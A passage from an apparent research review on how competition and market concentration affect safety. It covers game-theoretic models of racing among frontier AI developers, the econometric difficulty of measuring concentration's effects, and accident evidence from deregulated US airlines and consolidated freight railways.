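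Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt matters for policy, because players in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement, while those in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will cooperate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does. It argues that people may overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

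*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that making the catastrophe worse deters nobody from deploying, because the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In the right-hand column of the table, for example, where the rival builds, a company faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it builds or waits, so only the prize affects its choice.

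The loss does not cancel out if the rival would wait, or if joining the race makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a second company's entry raises the risk from 20 to 30 per cent because both companies then hurry. Joining has an expected cost of $115 billion, compared with $100 billion for staying out, so the company stays out. In race models where competition reduces precautions, each firm has this reason to hold back, but it counts only its own losses.

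The stag hunt also gives a separate argument for having fewer developers. At a 20 per cent risk, a company in the example with a single rival should wait if it is at least two-thirds sure that the rival will too. If it gives each rival an independent 80 per cent chance of waiting, it should therefore wait when it has one rival. With four rivals, the chance that all of them wait is only 41 per cent. This argument is about trust between developers, not how careful each would be on its own, and it fits Amodei's confidence at Davos that he and Hassabis could reach an agreement.

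In most of these models, firms decide only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each sees what the other does. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. If both firms race, both their profits grow faster. Suppose that racing adds 20 percentage points to annual profit growth, and that safety knowledge advances at half the racing speed. Slowing down to match it halves the added growth, so doing so benefits both firms only if racing would carry a risk of disaster of more than about 10 per cent a year.

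A shared benefit is not enough to prevent racing, since either firm might still gain by pulling ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh study equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race. They find that firms always race when the hazard is low, may either race or pace when it is moderate, and always pace when it is high. Two firms can therefore race indefinitely or restrain each other without a merger. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their newest models, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds. Openness often increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it helps here because firms can keep adjusting their speed and can use the information to respond to a rival's move.

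### How much of the danger comes from rivalry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a calibrated model of a race among three labs to estimate the effect of rivalry. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent. When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 4 per cent.

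Most of that improvement comes from delay, which gives safety knowledge time to accumulate before the most dangerous systems arrive. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety but could still race, the probability would fall only to 54 per cent. A study that counted only safety budgets would therefore miss most of the improvement.

The labs hurry because they are competing for the prize and because each of the three counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, averaged over the order in which the two forces are removed. Its share is 44 per cent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. After a merger from three labs to two, the labs would still compete for the prize, and each would still ignore half of the hazard it adds.

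Adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in the calibrated cases. Again, there are alternatives to a merger. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the pace they would keep under a rule that binds everyone. Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than such a rule because its rivals slow only part of the way. Commitment by one firm therefore looks less effective here than in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account.

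The size of these effects depends heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements rather than measurements, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the assumed speed. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest reproduces that speed. The model therefore gives the consequences of racing this hard but is not evidence that labs do so. The common rule also ignores harm to people outside the labs, so a planner who counted that harm might choose a different pace.

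### When competition makes developers more careful

A developer without rivals can also be reckless. Choi and colleagues begin with a monopolist that can deploy an AI system now or test it first. Its interests match society's only if the ratio of the harm it does not pay for to its own liability equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. If an unsafe system would do $100 billion of harm and the firm would pay $20 billion of that, the remaining $80 billion is four times its liability. If a safe system would earn the firm $10 billion, consumers would then have to gain four times as much, or $40 billion, for the interests to match. If they would gain only $10 billion, the monopolist is too eager to deploy.

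The next version of the model has two firms, which either compete or maximise their joint profit, as a merged firm would. The first firm to deploy gets a larger market share, which can lead rivals to deploy too early. But deployment also reveals whether a system is safe, and a rival with similar technology learns from the result, so each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, rivals go from deploying too early to deploying too little. When the probability is higher still, neither rivals nor a merged firm would deploy early, so competition has no effect on caution. These results assume that firms can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system, which may not be possible after a loss of control.

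*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies ordinary failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risk. In the paper's setup, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Accidents cost the agencies money, and both they and the provider can pay for further safety training. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. Daughety and Reinganum found the same business stealing among manufacturers.

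The provider may invest too little in safety, even compared with the level that would maximise the industry's profit, because it negotiates a fee with each agency and so receives only part of the value of its safety work. If training that costs $1 million would save the agencies $1.5 million, but the provider could recover only half of that saving in fees, it would not do the training. The provider corresponds to a frontier developer and has no competitors, yet it can still underinvest. In the model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, though a strict one reduces profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

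Tsoy also describes a 2025 model by Jagadeesan and co-authors in which a new provider can enter the market only if its AI model is safe enough compared with the others. Safety then helps determine how many firms there are, so a market could be both concentrated and safe without concentration having caused the safety.

Tsoy's model and the race models give opposite results partly because they are built on different assumptions about whether safety work sets a developer back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. In Tsoy's model, safety training lowers the firm's costs without making the product less useful. Real safety work includes both kinds. Training a chatbot not to insult customers helps to sell it, whereas spending months testing a finished model for risks of rare catastrophes mainly delays its release. Competition is more likely to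 encourage the chatbot training than the months of testing.

### Unequal developers

In many race models, developers are equals or have abilities drawn from the same range. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of international technology races, instead has a leader and a laggard. The laggard deploys a risky technology only after catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is weak. The gap between developers can therefore matter as much as their number.

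The effect of a merger therefore depends on which developers combine, even when the number left is the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information and enmity at 1, the leader's level of precautions equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 5, 4.3 and 3. The leader has a lead of 0.7, so the risk of disaster is 30 per cent. If the other two merge and reach a capability of 4.8, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. If the leader buys the runner-up instead, its lead is at least 2, so it takes full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

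## Why the effect of concentration on safety is hard to measure

Comparing safety in industries with few firms and industries with many is not enough to test these models, because market structure and safety can affect each other or share a cause. A correlation between them therefore does not show that concentration affects safety. Economists call this problem endogeneity. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), a Liberty Street Economics post by three Federal Reserve economists, gives an example from lending. Credit may grow quickly in a town with many banks because a thriving local economy both attracted the banks and raised demand for loans.

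### How safety and structure become entangled

Accidents can change a market's structure. Suppose four of ten equal-sized airlines are careless, and crashes and lawsuits put them out of business. If the other six divide the passengers equally, the HHI rises from 1,000 to 1,667 and the accident rate falls. Concentration would seem to have made flying safer, although no airline became more careful. Something like this happened in American meat processing before 1996, when large slaughter plants with poor sanitation were more likely to close than other plants.

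Closures also distort the data. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) mentions a group of 19 jet airlines that started up after the United States deregulated air travel in 1978. Most had gone out of business by the time the paper was written. A study of surviving airlines would miss the ones that closed, although closing does not prove they were unsafe.

Safety rules can also concentrate a market, because complying with them often involves fixed costs that burden small firms most. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to analyse their hazards and follow a written plan for controlling them. The rule took effect at different times depending on plant size (*Choices* magazine, 2002). *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation Cause Slaughter Plants to Exit?* (Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns, 2007) found that small meat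 plants were more likely to close during the phase-in than before it, and less likely to close afterwards. Small poultry plants showed little change during the phase-in. If the rule made meat safer, it raised both safety and concentration without either causing the other.

New technology can also affect both concentration and safety. A jet engine that is more reliable but very expensive to develop may reduce crashes while leaving only a few manufacturers in business. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reviews long-run studies of single industries and finds that technological advances matter a great deal for how those industries develop. Regulation can change both too, for example when a law opens a market to new firms and funds more inspectors.

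Concentration looks more protective than it is when unsafe firms close or when the cost of safety rules drives small firms out, because both raise safety and concentration together. Technology can bias the estimate in either direction. For example, a cheap testing tool might improve safety and also help small firms enter, which would make concentration look less protective than it is.

### Where a market begins and ends

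Researchers also have to decide which firms belong to the same market. Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, notes that defining a market too broadly understates its concentration and defining it too narrowly overstates it. Official statistics often group products by how factories make them. The US Census puts paint cans and soda cans in one industry and plastic bottles in another, even though a drinks company can switch from soda cans to bottles but not to paint cans.

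How broadly researchers define a market can determine whether they find that concentration rose or fell. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2021), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, used surveys of the brands that Americans bought between 1994 and 2019. Concentration fell in narrowly defined product markets but rose when the researchers combined those markets into broad sectors. They attribute this to efficient companies expanding into neighbouring products, which gave each product more sellers and each sector larger firms.

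Airlines show the same discrepancy. After four major mergers, four companies carried about 85 per cent of American passengers. Yet *Airline Competition* (2014), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found little change in the average number of competitors in the markets that serve most passengers. This can happen when merging airlines mostly fly different routes. *Have Airline Mergers in the United States Reduced Domestic Market Concentration?* puts the HHI that the average passenger faces at ten times the industry-wide figure.

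Measuring airline concentration by route makes sense for studying fares, since a traveller to Boston cannot use a cheap flight to Denver. It is less well suited to studying safety, because an airline trains pilots and sets maintenance schedules for its whole network. Similarly, an AI developer may have many rivals in customer service and few in coding, but it tests one underlying model for both.

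### What is wrong with regressions on the HHI

For decades economists studied competition by running regressions of prices or profits on concentration. A regression estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding other measured quantities fixed. *Do Increasing Markups Matter?* (Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton, 2019) argues that such regressions do not show what concentration causes. Those three economists and 23 others wrote *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI in merger review* (Miller, Berry and colleagues, 2022), which objects that price and the HHI, a measure of concentration, both result from demand, costs and whatever drives those. The same objection applies to regressions of accident rates on concentration. Adding variables to the regression helps only with causes that somebody has measured.

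The relationship between concentration and competition does not even have a constant sign, as Syverson shows with two standard models. In the Cournot model, firms sell identical goods and compete by choosing how much to produce. The average margin, as a share of the price, is then

HHI ÷ ε,

where the HHI runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10,000, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If ε is 2, five equal firms earn an average margin of 10 per cent and two earn 25 per cent. More concentration goes with weaker competition.

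In Syverson's other example, firms have different costs and sell differentiated products. If customers become more willing to switch between products, high-cost firms lose sales or close, and the lowest-cost firms gain market share. Stronger competition therefore raises concentration and lowers margins. The average margin is proportional to the cube root of a parameter for customers' reluctance to switch, so cutting that parameter to an eighth halves the margin. The surviving firms' average profit still rises because they sell much more.

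A researcher who finds safer products in more concentrated markets may therefore have found a benefit of strong competition. Theories of safety also predict opposing effects in the switching example. Each surviving firm can spread a fixed safety cost over more units, which favours care, but it also earns less on each unit, so it may have less reason to fear losing customers.

The HHI still usefully describes a market, and it has a role in merger control. Miller and colleagues think economic theory supports the legal presumption against mergers that make a concentrated market more concentrated. Nocke and Whinston (2022) find a basis for screening mergers by how much they would change the index, not by its level. Both arguments are about harm to competition, mainly through higher prices, so neither shows how large a merger must be before it affects safety. Researchers can still study changes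 in concentration, as long as something outside the firms' control caused them.

### Research designs that can isolate an effect

A natural experiment is a rule or event outside the firms' control that changes competition in some places but not others. Economists learn from natural experiments in three main ways.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose a merger removes a competitor from some ferry routes, and mishaps on those routes fall from 10 to 8 per 100,000 trips. On the routes the merger did not affect, they fall from 10 to 7 because all ferries have installed better radar. The merger's estimated effect is one extra mishap per 100,000 trips, even though mishaps fell on its routes. Economists have used this method to study airline mergers, and GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026) reviews studies of what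 happened to fares and service on routes that lost a competitor.

The method is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the merger. Researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand, but that cannot guarantee they would have continued to. The staggered meat rule made large and small plants comply at different times, for example, but they might have been changing at different rates anyway. The merger must also leave the comparison group unaffected. If the merged ferry company moved its best crews from the comparison routes to the routes being studied, the comparison would fail. For frontier AI, a suitable comparison group barely exists, because the developers compete worldwide and a merger between two of them would affect all the rest.

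An instrument is something that changes competition but can affect safety only through competition, such as a lottery for docking permits. Suppose the routes chosen by the lottery gain half a competitor on average, and then have two more mishaps per 100,000 trips than the other routes. Dividing two by a half gives an estimate of four extra mishaps per 100,000 trips for each additional competitor. The lottery must change the number of competitors by enough to measure, and it must have no separate effect on safety. No statistical test can fully confirm the second condition. A new dock might violate it, because the dock would let in more companies but might also prevent collisions by relieving a crowded harbour.

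Regression discontinuity uses a cutoff in a rule. In the late nineteenth century, opening a national bank in an American town with more than 6,000 inhabitants required twice as much capital as in a smaller town. Towns of 5,900 and 6,100 people were probably alike in most ways, but a new bank could enter the smaller one more easily. According to Liberty Street Economics, the requirement applied only to new banks, so established banks on either side of the cutoff faced the same rules and differed only in how exposed they were to new rivals.

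This design works only if nothing else changes at the cutoff and nobody can manipulate which side a town falls on. A narrower band around 6,000 makes the towns more alike but leaves fewer of them to study. The result strictly applies only to towns near the cutoff and may not hold in a large city.

### How many accidents a study needs

Even a perfect natural experiment may include too few accidents to show whether concentration affects safety. Suppose two groups of airlines make the same number of flights, but one group has 25 per cent more accidents on average. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the safer group averages λ accidents, the other averages 1.25λ, and the expected difference is 0.25λ. The variance of the observed difference is λ + 1.25λ = 2.25λ, so its standard deviation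 is 1.5√λ.

Researchers usually want no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80 per cent power. Together, these require an expected difference of about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations:

0.25λ = 2.8 × 1.5√λ.

Dividing both sides by 0.25√λ gives √λ = 16.8, so λ is about 280. The same calculation for other differences gives these approximate numbers:

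| Extra accidents in the riskier group | Accidents needed in the safer group | Accidents needed in the riskier group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 | 1,810 |
| 25% | 280 | 350 |
| 50% | 80 | 120 |
| 100% | 24 | 47 |

If each group makes 5 million flights a year and the safer group has one fatal accident per 5 million flights, a study would need 280 years of records to detect the 25 per cent difference in accident rates. Real studies may need more, because accident rates vary between firms for reasons unrelated to competition. If all the accidents come from only two markets, any other difference between those markets could also explain the result.

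With a tenth as many accidents, a study would detect the 25 per cent difference only about one time in seven. Failing to find an effect would therefore be weak evidence that there is none, which is Rose's concern about early studies of airline finances and safety. The expected number of accidents would be 28 in the safer group and 35 in the other, a difference of 7, but the observed difference would have to be about 16 or more to be statistically significant. Any study that found a significant effect in the right direction would therefore exaggerate it to more than twice its real size.

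The worst hazards may have caused no accidents to count. Statisticians then use the rule of three: if no event has occurred in n years of operation, the rate is unlikely to exceed 3/n a year. The rule follows from the Poisson formula, under which the chance of seeing no events when λ are expected is e^−λ. That chance is about 5 per cent when λ is 3, and smaller when λ is higher.

Suppose five AI developers have each worked for four years without causing a catastrophe. Their combined 20 developer-years make an annual risk above 3/20, or 15 per cent per developer, unlikely, but a risk of 10 per cent would still be consistent with the record. Even this weak bound assumes that the risk stays constant, whereas developers keep building more capable systems.

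### When a careful firm looks worse

Researchers often study events that are more common than accidents, such as near misses, product recalls or violations that inspectors find. These provide larger samples, but the counts also depend on how hard people look for problems and whether they report them. Suppose a careful firm has 100 dangerous incidents and reports 90 of them, while a careless firm has 200 and reports 60. The careful firm appears 50 per cent more dangerous in the reports, although it has half as many incidents. Airlines that entered the market after deregulation reported fewer near-collisions than established airlines, but Rose raises the possibility that this reflects their reporting habits.

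Recalls, violations, repair times and published test results are imperfect substitutes for a direct measure of safety, because each also depends on how faults are found and recorded. A carmaker that tests its old models thoroughly will find more reasons to recall them. Inspectors record more violations at factories they visit often, and they may visit most often where they already suspect trouble. Repair time depends on the date from which it is counted, so a company that is slow to acknowledge a fault can appear quick to fix it. An AI developer that tests its models for dangerous behaviour more often will likewise find more of it to publish.

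If such errors were unrelated to market structure, they would mostly make an effect harder to detect. But competition may change what gets reported. A rival may publicise a firm's faults, or the firm may hide its own faults for fear of losing customers. A rise in reported incidents after a new competitor enters could mean more danger, more openness or both. Researchers can reduce the problem by counting events that are hard to hide, such as deaths, or by using inspections of randomly chosen sites. They can also check whether a substitute measure predicts serious accidents.

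### Laboratory experiments

Experimenters can avoid endogeneity by randomly assigning people to compete or not. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports online experiments designed by 45 research teams to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The organisers randomly assigned each of 18,123 participants to one design, and to either its competitive or its non-competitive version. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and received £0.10 for each. In the competitive version, they also received £0.70 if they reported more than another participant. The researchers measured how much people overstated their scores. Other designs measured donations to charity or generosity to other players.

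Competition slightly worsened behaviour. When the organisers analysed all the experiments in the same way, the average effect was −0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). The teams' own planned analyses gave an average of −0.085. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive group would behave better than a random person from the other group about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

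Results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. The standard deviation of the true effects was 0.169, about twice the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The half of the designs that the teams rated highest for quality showed no clear average effect.

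People who compete for small sums in an online experiment differ from firms in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Firms face lawsuits, inspectors and customers who may return, all of which were absent from the five-minute puzzle task. They also divide decisions among many employees, some of whom may object to a risk while others never learn of it. Lying about a puzzle score is plainly dishonest, whereas safety investment often involves judgement about uncertain hazards.

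The experiments also compared competition with no competition, but a merger that reduces five developers to two leaves competition in place. Even in the laboratory, it is unclear whether behaviour steadily worsens as competition gets stronger. *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* cites an experiment in which unethical behaviour was most likely at a medium level of competition, and nobody has yet established why.

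## Accident records of airlines and railways

Until 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board restricted price competition among American airlines and controlled which airlines could serve each route. Congress then removed these controls but kept the safety rules, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. If price competition makes firms skimp on precautions that customers cannot see, accidents should have become more common after the reform, or at least declined more slowly than before.

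### Accident rates after deregulation

Rose (1991) reports that the accident rate per million flights was 54 per cent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Flying had already been getting safer for decades, so this drop does not show that competition helped. Rose therefore fitted a trend to accident rates from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to later years. Later rates stayed close to the trend, though they were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990, a period too short to tell chance from a real change.

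Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, fitted his trend to 1960 to 1978 and got a less reassuring result. Accidents per flight levelled off after 1978 and ended up well above the extended trend. The starting year probably explains part of the disagreement. The accident rate fell by only 0.4 per cent a year in the 1950s, but by 5.6 per cent in the 1960s and 8.2 per cent in the 1970s, so a trend that leaves out the 1950s predicts a steeper decline. Savage doubts that deregulation caused the levelling off, because jet aircraft and better air traffic control had produced the earlier gains and nothing comparable arrived in the 1980s. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978.

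The causes of accidents are better evidence of whether airlines skimped on safety. If they had, equipment failure and pilot error should have caused a growing share of accidents. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, whose work Rose reviews, compared accidents in 1970–78 with those in 1979–85. The established airlines' overall accident rate fell by 54 per cent, and their rate of accidents from equipment failure fell by 71 per cent. Their rate of accidents from pilot error fell at least as fast as the overall rate.

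In *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, Kennet (1993) studied the histories of Pratt & Whitney jet engines. He found that airlines ran them for significantly more hours between major overhauls after deregulation, but the engines did not shut down in flight any more often. Kennet concludes that competition led airlines to time overhauls better, and perhaps to do the work better. In *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (1994), he modelled an airline that weighs the cost of an overhaul against the risk of engine failure. The model fits the records after deregulation but not before, which suggests that airlines had not previously timed overhauls to minimise their costs. But he had only 42 engine histories, and shutdowns are rare, so he could have missed a modest increase in danger.

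A researcher who measured safety by maintenance alone would have concluded that competition made flying more dangerous. Maintenance spending can also be a misleading measure of safety. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) divided airlines by maintenance spending per mile and found that the low spenders had significantly fewer accidents per flight than the high spenders in five of six periods. Rose suspected that international routes or older aircraft raised both maintenance costs and accident rates.

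Deregulation also let in new airlines, and how their safety compares with that of established airlines depends on which accidents one counts. Between 1979 and 1986, passengers on 19 of the newcomers faced a 1 in 870,000 risk of death per flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But only three of the 19 had a fatal crash, and each had only one. William Evans, whose work is also in Rose's survey, counted all accidents and found that newcomers had about half the accident rate of established airlines. He thought the reason might be that the FAA watched newcomers more closely.

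Lower fares also affected safety, independently of airlines' precautions, by drawing travellers out of their cars. Savage estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year but saved 200 to 300 lives a year through this shift.

### Profits and accidents

The argument that deregulation endangers passengers has two steps: competition lowers profits, and airlines with low profits spend less on safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the second step with records of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. On average, an airline in the sample had 1.35 accidents a year, of which 0.17 were fatal. She modelled the number of accidents as a Poisson variable, with

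expected accidents = flights × exp(b₀ + b₁ × margin + other terms).

The margin is the airline's operating profit as a share of its revenue in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking a fall in profit caused by an accident for the accident's cause. The other terms control for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, operations in Alaska, and changes over time that affected all airlines.

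Rose estimated b₁ at −0.969, which implies that an airline with a margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher had 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.537 and a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from a drop of about 15 per cent in accidents to a slight increase.

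Rose tested whether profitable airlines were safer only because good managers produce both profit and safety. When she compared each airline with its own average over the years, the estimated effect of profit on safety became larger and more precise, so stable differences in management do not explain it.

She also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. There were 87 incidents per million flights, compared with 3 accidents. The next table shows what her estimates imply for a 5-percentage-point increase in the margin, comparing each airline with itself.

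| Size of airline (flights a year) | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 75,000) | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Medium (75,000 to 225,000) | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Large (over 225,000) | 3% fewer, not distinguishable from zero | 4% more |

The accident data alone are too sparse to prove that the effects differ among the three groups, but the difference is clear in the incident data. However, incident counts depend on what airlines report. The model estimates that international flights had only 1 to 5 per cent as many incidents as comparable domestic flights, and Rose attributes this at least partly to airlines not reporting them.

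Rose offers several reasons why profit might matter less for large airlines. They can borrow more easily in a bad year, and the FAA may inspect them more closely. They also fly so often that their accident record is a more reliable measure of their safety, which makes it harder for them to cut precautions unnoticed. Even the small airlines in her sample were large by industry standards, since she had to leave out commuter airlines for lack of data.

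Industry-wide figures show no such effect. Rose compared the industry's average margin with its accident rate from 1956 to 1984 and found that lower margins went with slightly fewer accidents, but the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. With only 29 yearly observations, this is weak evidence against her later finding. The two results are also compatible if large airlines, which make most of the flights, hardly react to a year of low profits.

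Later studies disagree about smaller airlines. Raghavan and Rhoades found the same pattern as Rose among American airlines between 1980 and 2002. More profitable regional airlines were safer, but there was no clear link between profit and safety among the major airlines. Georges Dionne and colleagues, however, found that small Canadian airlines with higher margins had more accidents between 1976 and 1987. They also found that airlines whose debts exceeded their assets were less safe, so the danger may come from financial distress, which margins measure poorly.

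Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University proposed a different relationship between profit and safety. He studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, a period with 915 accidents. BYU reports that accident risk was highest for airlines close to their profit target and fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent that an airline was above or below it. Madsen thinks that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. If he is right, a study that assumes a linear relationship could find that profit improves safety, harms it or makes no difference, depending on where most of its airlines stood relative to their targets.

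None of this research measures market power. An airline may earn a high margin because it has few rivals, because its costs are low, or because the economy is booming, and a monopolist with old aircraft can lose money. Expensive fuel also reduces profits without adding competitors. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, found that a 10 per cent rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by an 8 to 9 per cent increase in accidents and serious incidents.

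If mergers did raise margins, Rose's estimates imply only a small gain in safety. A merger that lifted an airline's margin from 5 to 8 per cent would reduce its accident rate by about 3 per cent on her average estimate. The merged airline would also tend to be large, and she found no clear effect of profit on the accident rates of large airlines.

### Why airlines rarely compete on safety

Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, explains why passengers mostly do not choose airlines by safety. If they did, competition could also make flying safer. Similar airlines in the same region have safety records that statisticians cannot tell apart, although standard theory predicts that two airlines on a route will offer different levels of safety. In that theory, equally safe airlines can compete only on price, and neither makes a profit. If one charges more for extra safety and the other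 offers a cheaper, riskier flight, both can make a profit.

Airlines compete on schedules and frequent-flier schemes rather than safety, mainly because passengers cannot tell which airlines are safer. Crashes are too rare to provide a safety ranking of ordinary airlines, and their causes are often unclear. Advertising extra safety might also put passengers off by reminding them that planes crash. Airlines do not know exactly how much safety a given sum will buy, because accidents usually follow a chain of failures. Safety regulation also rules out the cheapest and riskiest flights.

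By this logic, every airline should cut safety to the lowest level it can get away with. Savage thinks this has not happened because passengers recognise a notoriously bad airline and fear plane crashes far more than most other risks. An airline near bankruptcy has the strongest incentive to cut precautions, because it saves money now and may no longer exist by the time crashes result.

Passengers react only briefly to crashes. Rose reports that Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that an airline's crash had virtually no effect on demand for its flights between 1960 and 1977. In 13 cases after deregulation, the airline lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. Passengers might punish airlines more when they have a better choice of rivals, but the estimate is only marginally significant. In Taiwan, a crash also temporarily reduced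 demand for other airlines by about 5 per cent.

### Airline concentration and mergers

Stamolampros tested concentration directly, using 1,628 accidents and serious incidents among American airlines from June 1990 to December 2014. In a month when the industry's HHI rose by 1 per cent, airlines had about 3 per cent fewer accidents and serious incidents. The estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 6 per cent fewer to slightly more.

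The timing also casts doubt on the idea that concentration made airlines more careful. The model links accidents to changes in the HHI in the same month, but better training and maintenance would take longer to prevent accidents. Changes in flight schedules can also move the monthly HHI, even if no airline has merged or closed.

Most research on particular mergers examines outcomes other than safety. Yongmin Chen and Philip Gayle, whom Stamolampros cites, found that airline mergers reduced service quality on routes where the two airlines had competed. Such estimates can depend on the method used. Orchinik and Remer (2023), in *What's the Difference?*, applied three methods to four U.S. mergers, and the results sometimes differed even in the direction of the effect. One difficulty was that the mergers may also have affected the comparison routes.

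### Freight railways

American freight railways have far more accidents to study and have consolidated much further. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let them set their own prices and abandon unprofitable lines. The number of Class I railways, the largest category, fell from 80 in 1976 to 8 in 2015, while yearly accidents fell from 12,152 to 2,407. Shashoua, Sridhar and Mittal asked in *Safety in Numbers?* whether consolidation helped to reduce accidents. Their manuscript, which names no journal, covers nearly 200,000 accidents between 1975 and 2016, about two-thirds of them derailments.

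They treated each state as a market and calculated its HHI each quarter from the miles each railway's trains travelled. They then regressed the number of accidents on the HHI, adding controls step by step. The table converts their estimates into the effect of a 2,000-point rise in the HHI.

| Controls | Change in accidents per state per quarter |
|---|---|
| None | −6.0 |
| Traffic, number of railways, local economy | −5.3 |
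| Also fixed differences between states | −4.4 |
| Also national changes from year to year | −2.0 |
| Also seasons and regional changes from year to year | −1.1 |

The last row is their main result. They express it as 0.4 per cent fewer accidents for a 1 per cent rise in the HHI, but that figure uses the conditions of 2016, when accidents were few. At the average values for the whole period, the same estimate gives only about 0.14 per cent fewer.

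Adding controls removes more than four-fifths of the original association, much of it when the model allows for national changes over time. One such change was the Staggers Act, which allowed railways to earn more and merge. Better finances alone might have made them safer, and Shashoua and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked low profits to more railway accidents. Controls for each year and region remove whatever affected a whole region equally, but not changes within it. If traffic shifted to better track in states where railways were also consolidating, the model would wrongly attribute the safety gain to concentration. With data from 1990 onwards, after the upheaval of the first decade, the estimated effect of a 2,000-point rise in concentration shrinks to 0.4 accidents.

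States are also a poor match for railway markets, since freight often crosses several of them and trucks compete for it. Shashoua and colleagues did not know how far each railway's trains ran in each state, so they divided its total mileage equally among the states where it operated. A railway with 900 miles of traffic in Texas and 100 in Oklahoma would count as having 500 in each. When they instead divided the mileage according to the size of each state's workforce, the effect was smaller and significant only at the 10 per cent level.

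The result reverses if the study includes only Class I railways, which have about 80 per cent of the accidents. A 2,000-point rise in the HHI is then associated with about three more accidents per state per quarter. Shashoua and colleagues argue that leaving out small railways gives a misleading picture of the market. They also point out that this version of the model includes the number of Class I railways, which overlaps with concentration. Each additional Class I railway is associated with about seven more accidents. The HHI in this version therefore mostly measures how unequally a given number of large railways share the market, rather than how many there are.

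Shashoua and colleagues propose three ways consolidation could prevent accidents. Railways with more revenue can invest more in equipment. Merged railways need fewer employee hours, which saves money and lets them concentrate on their main business. They also spend less time switching cars from one company's trains to another's, which is dangerous work. When tested separately, capital spending appears to account for 67 per cent of the effect, employee hours for 78 per cent and switching for 68 per cent. These shares add up to more than 200 per cent, so the three must overlap.

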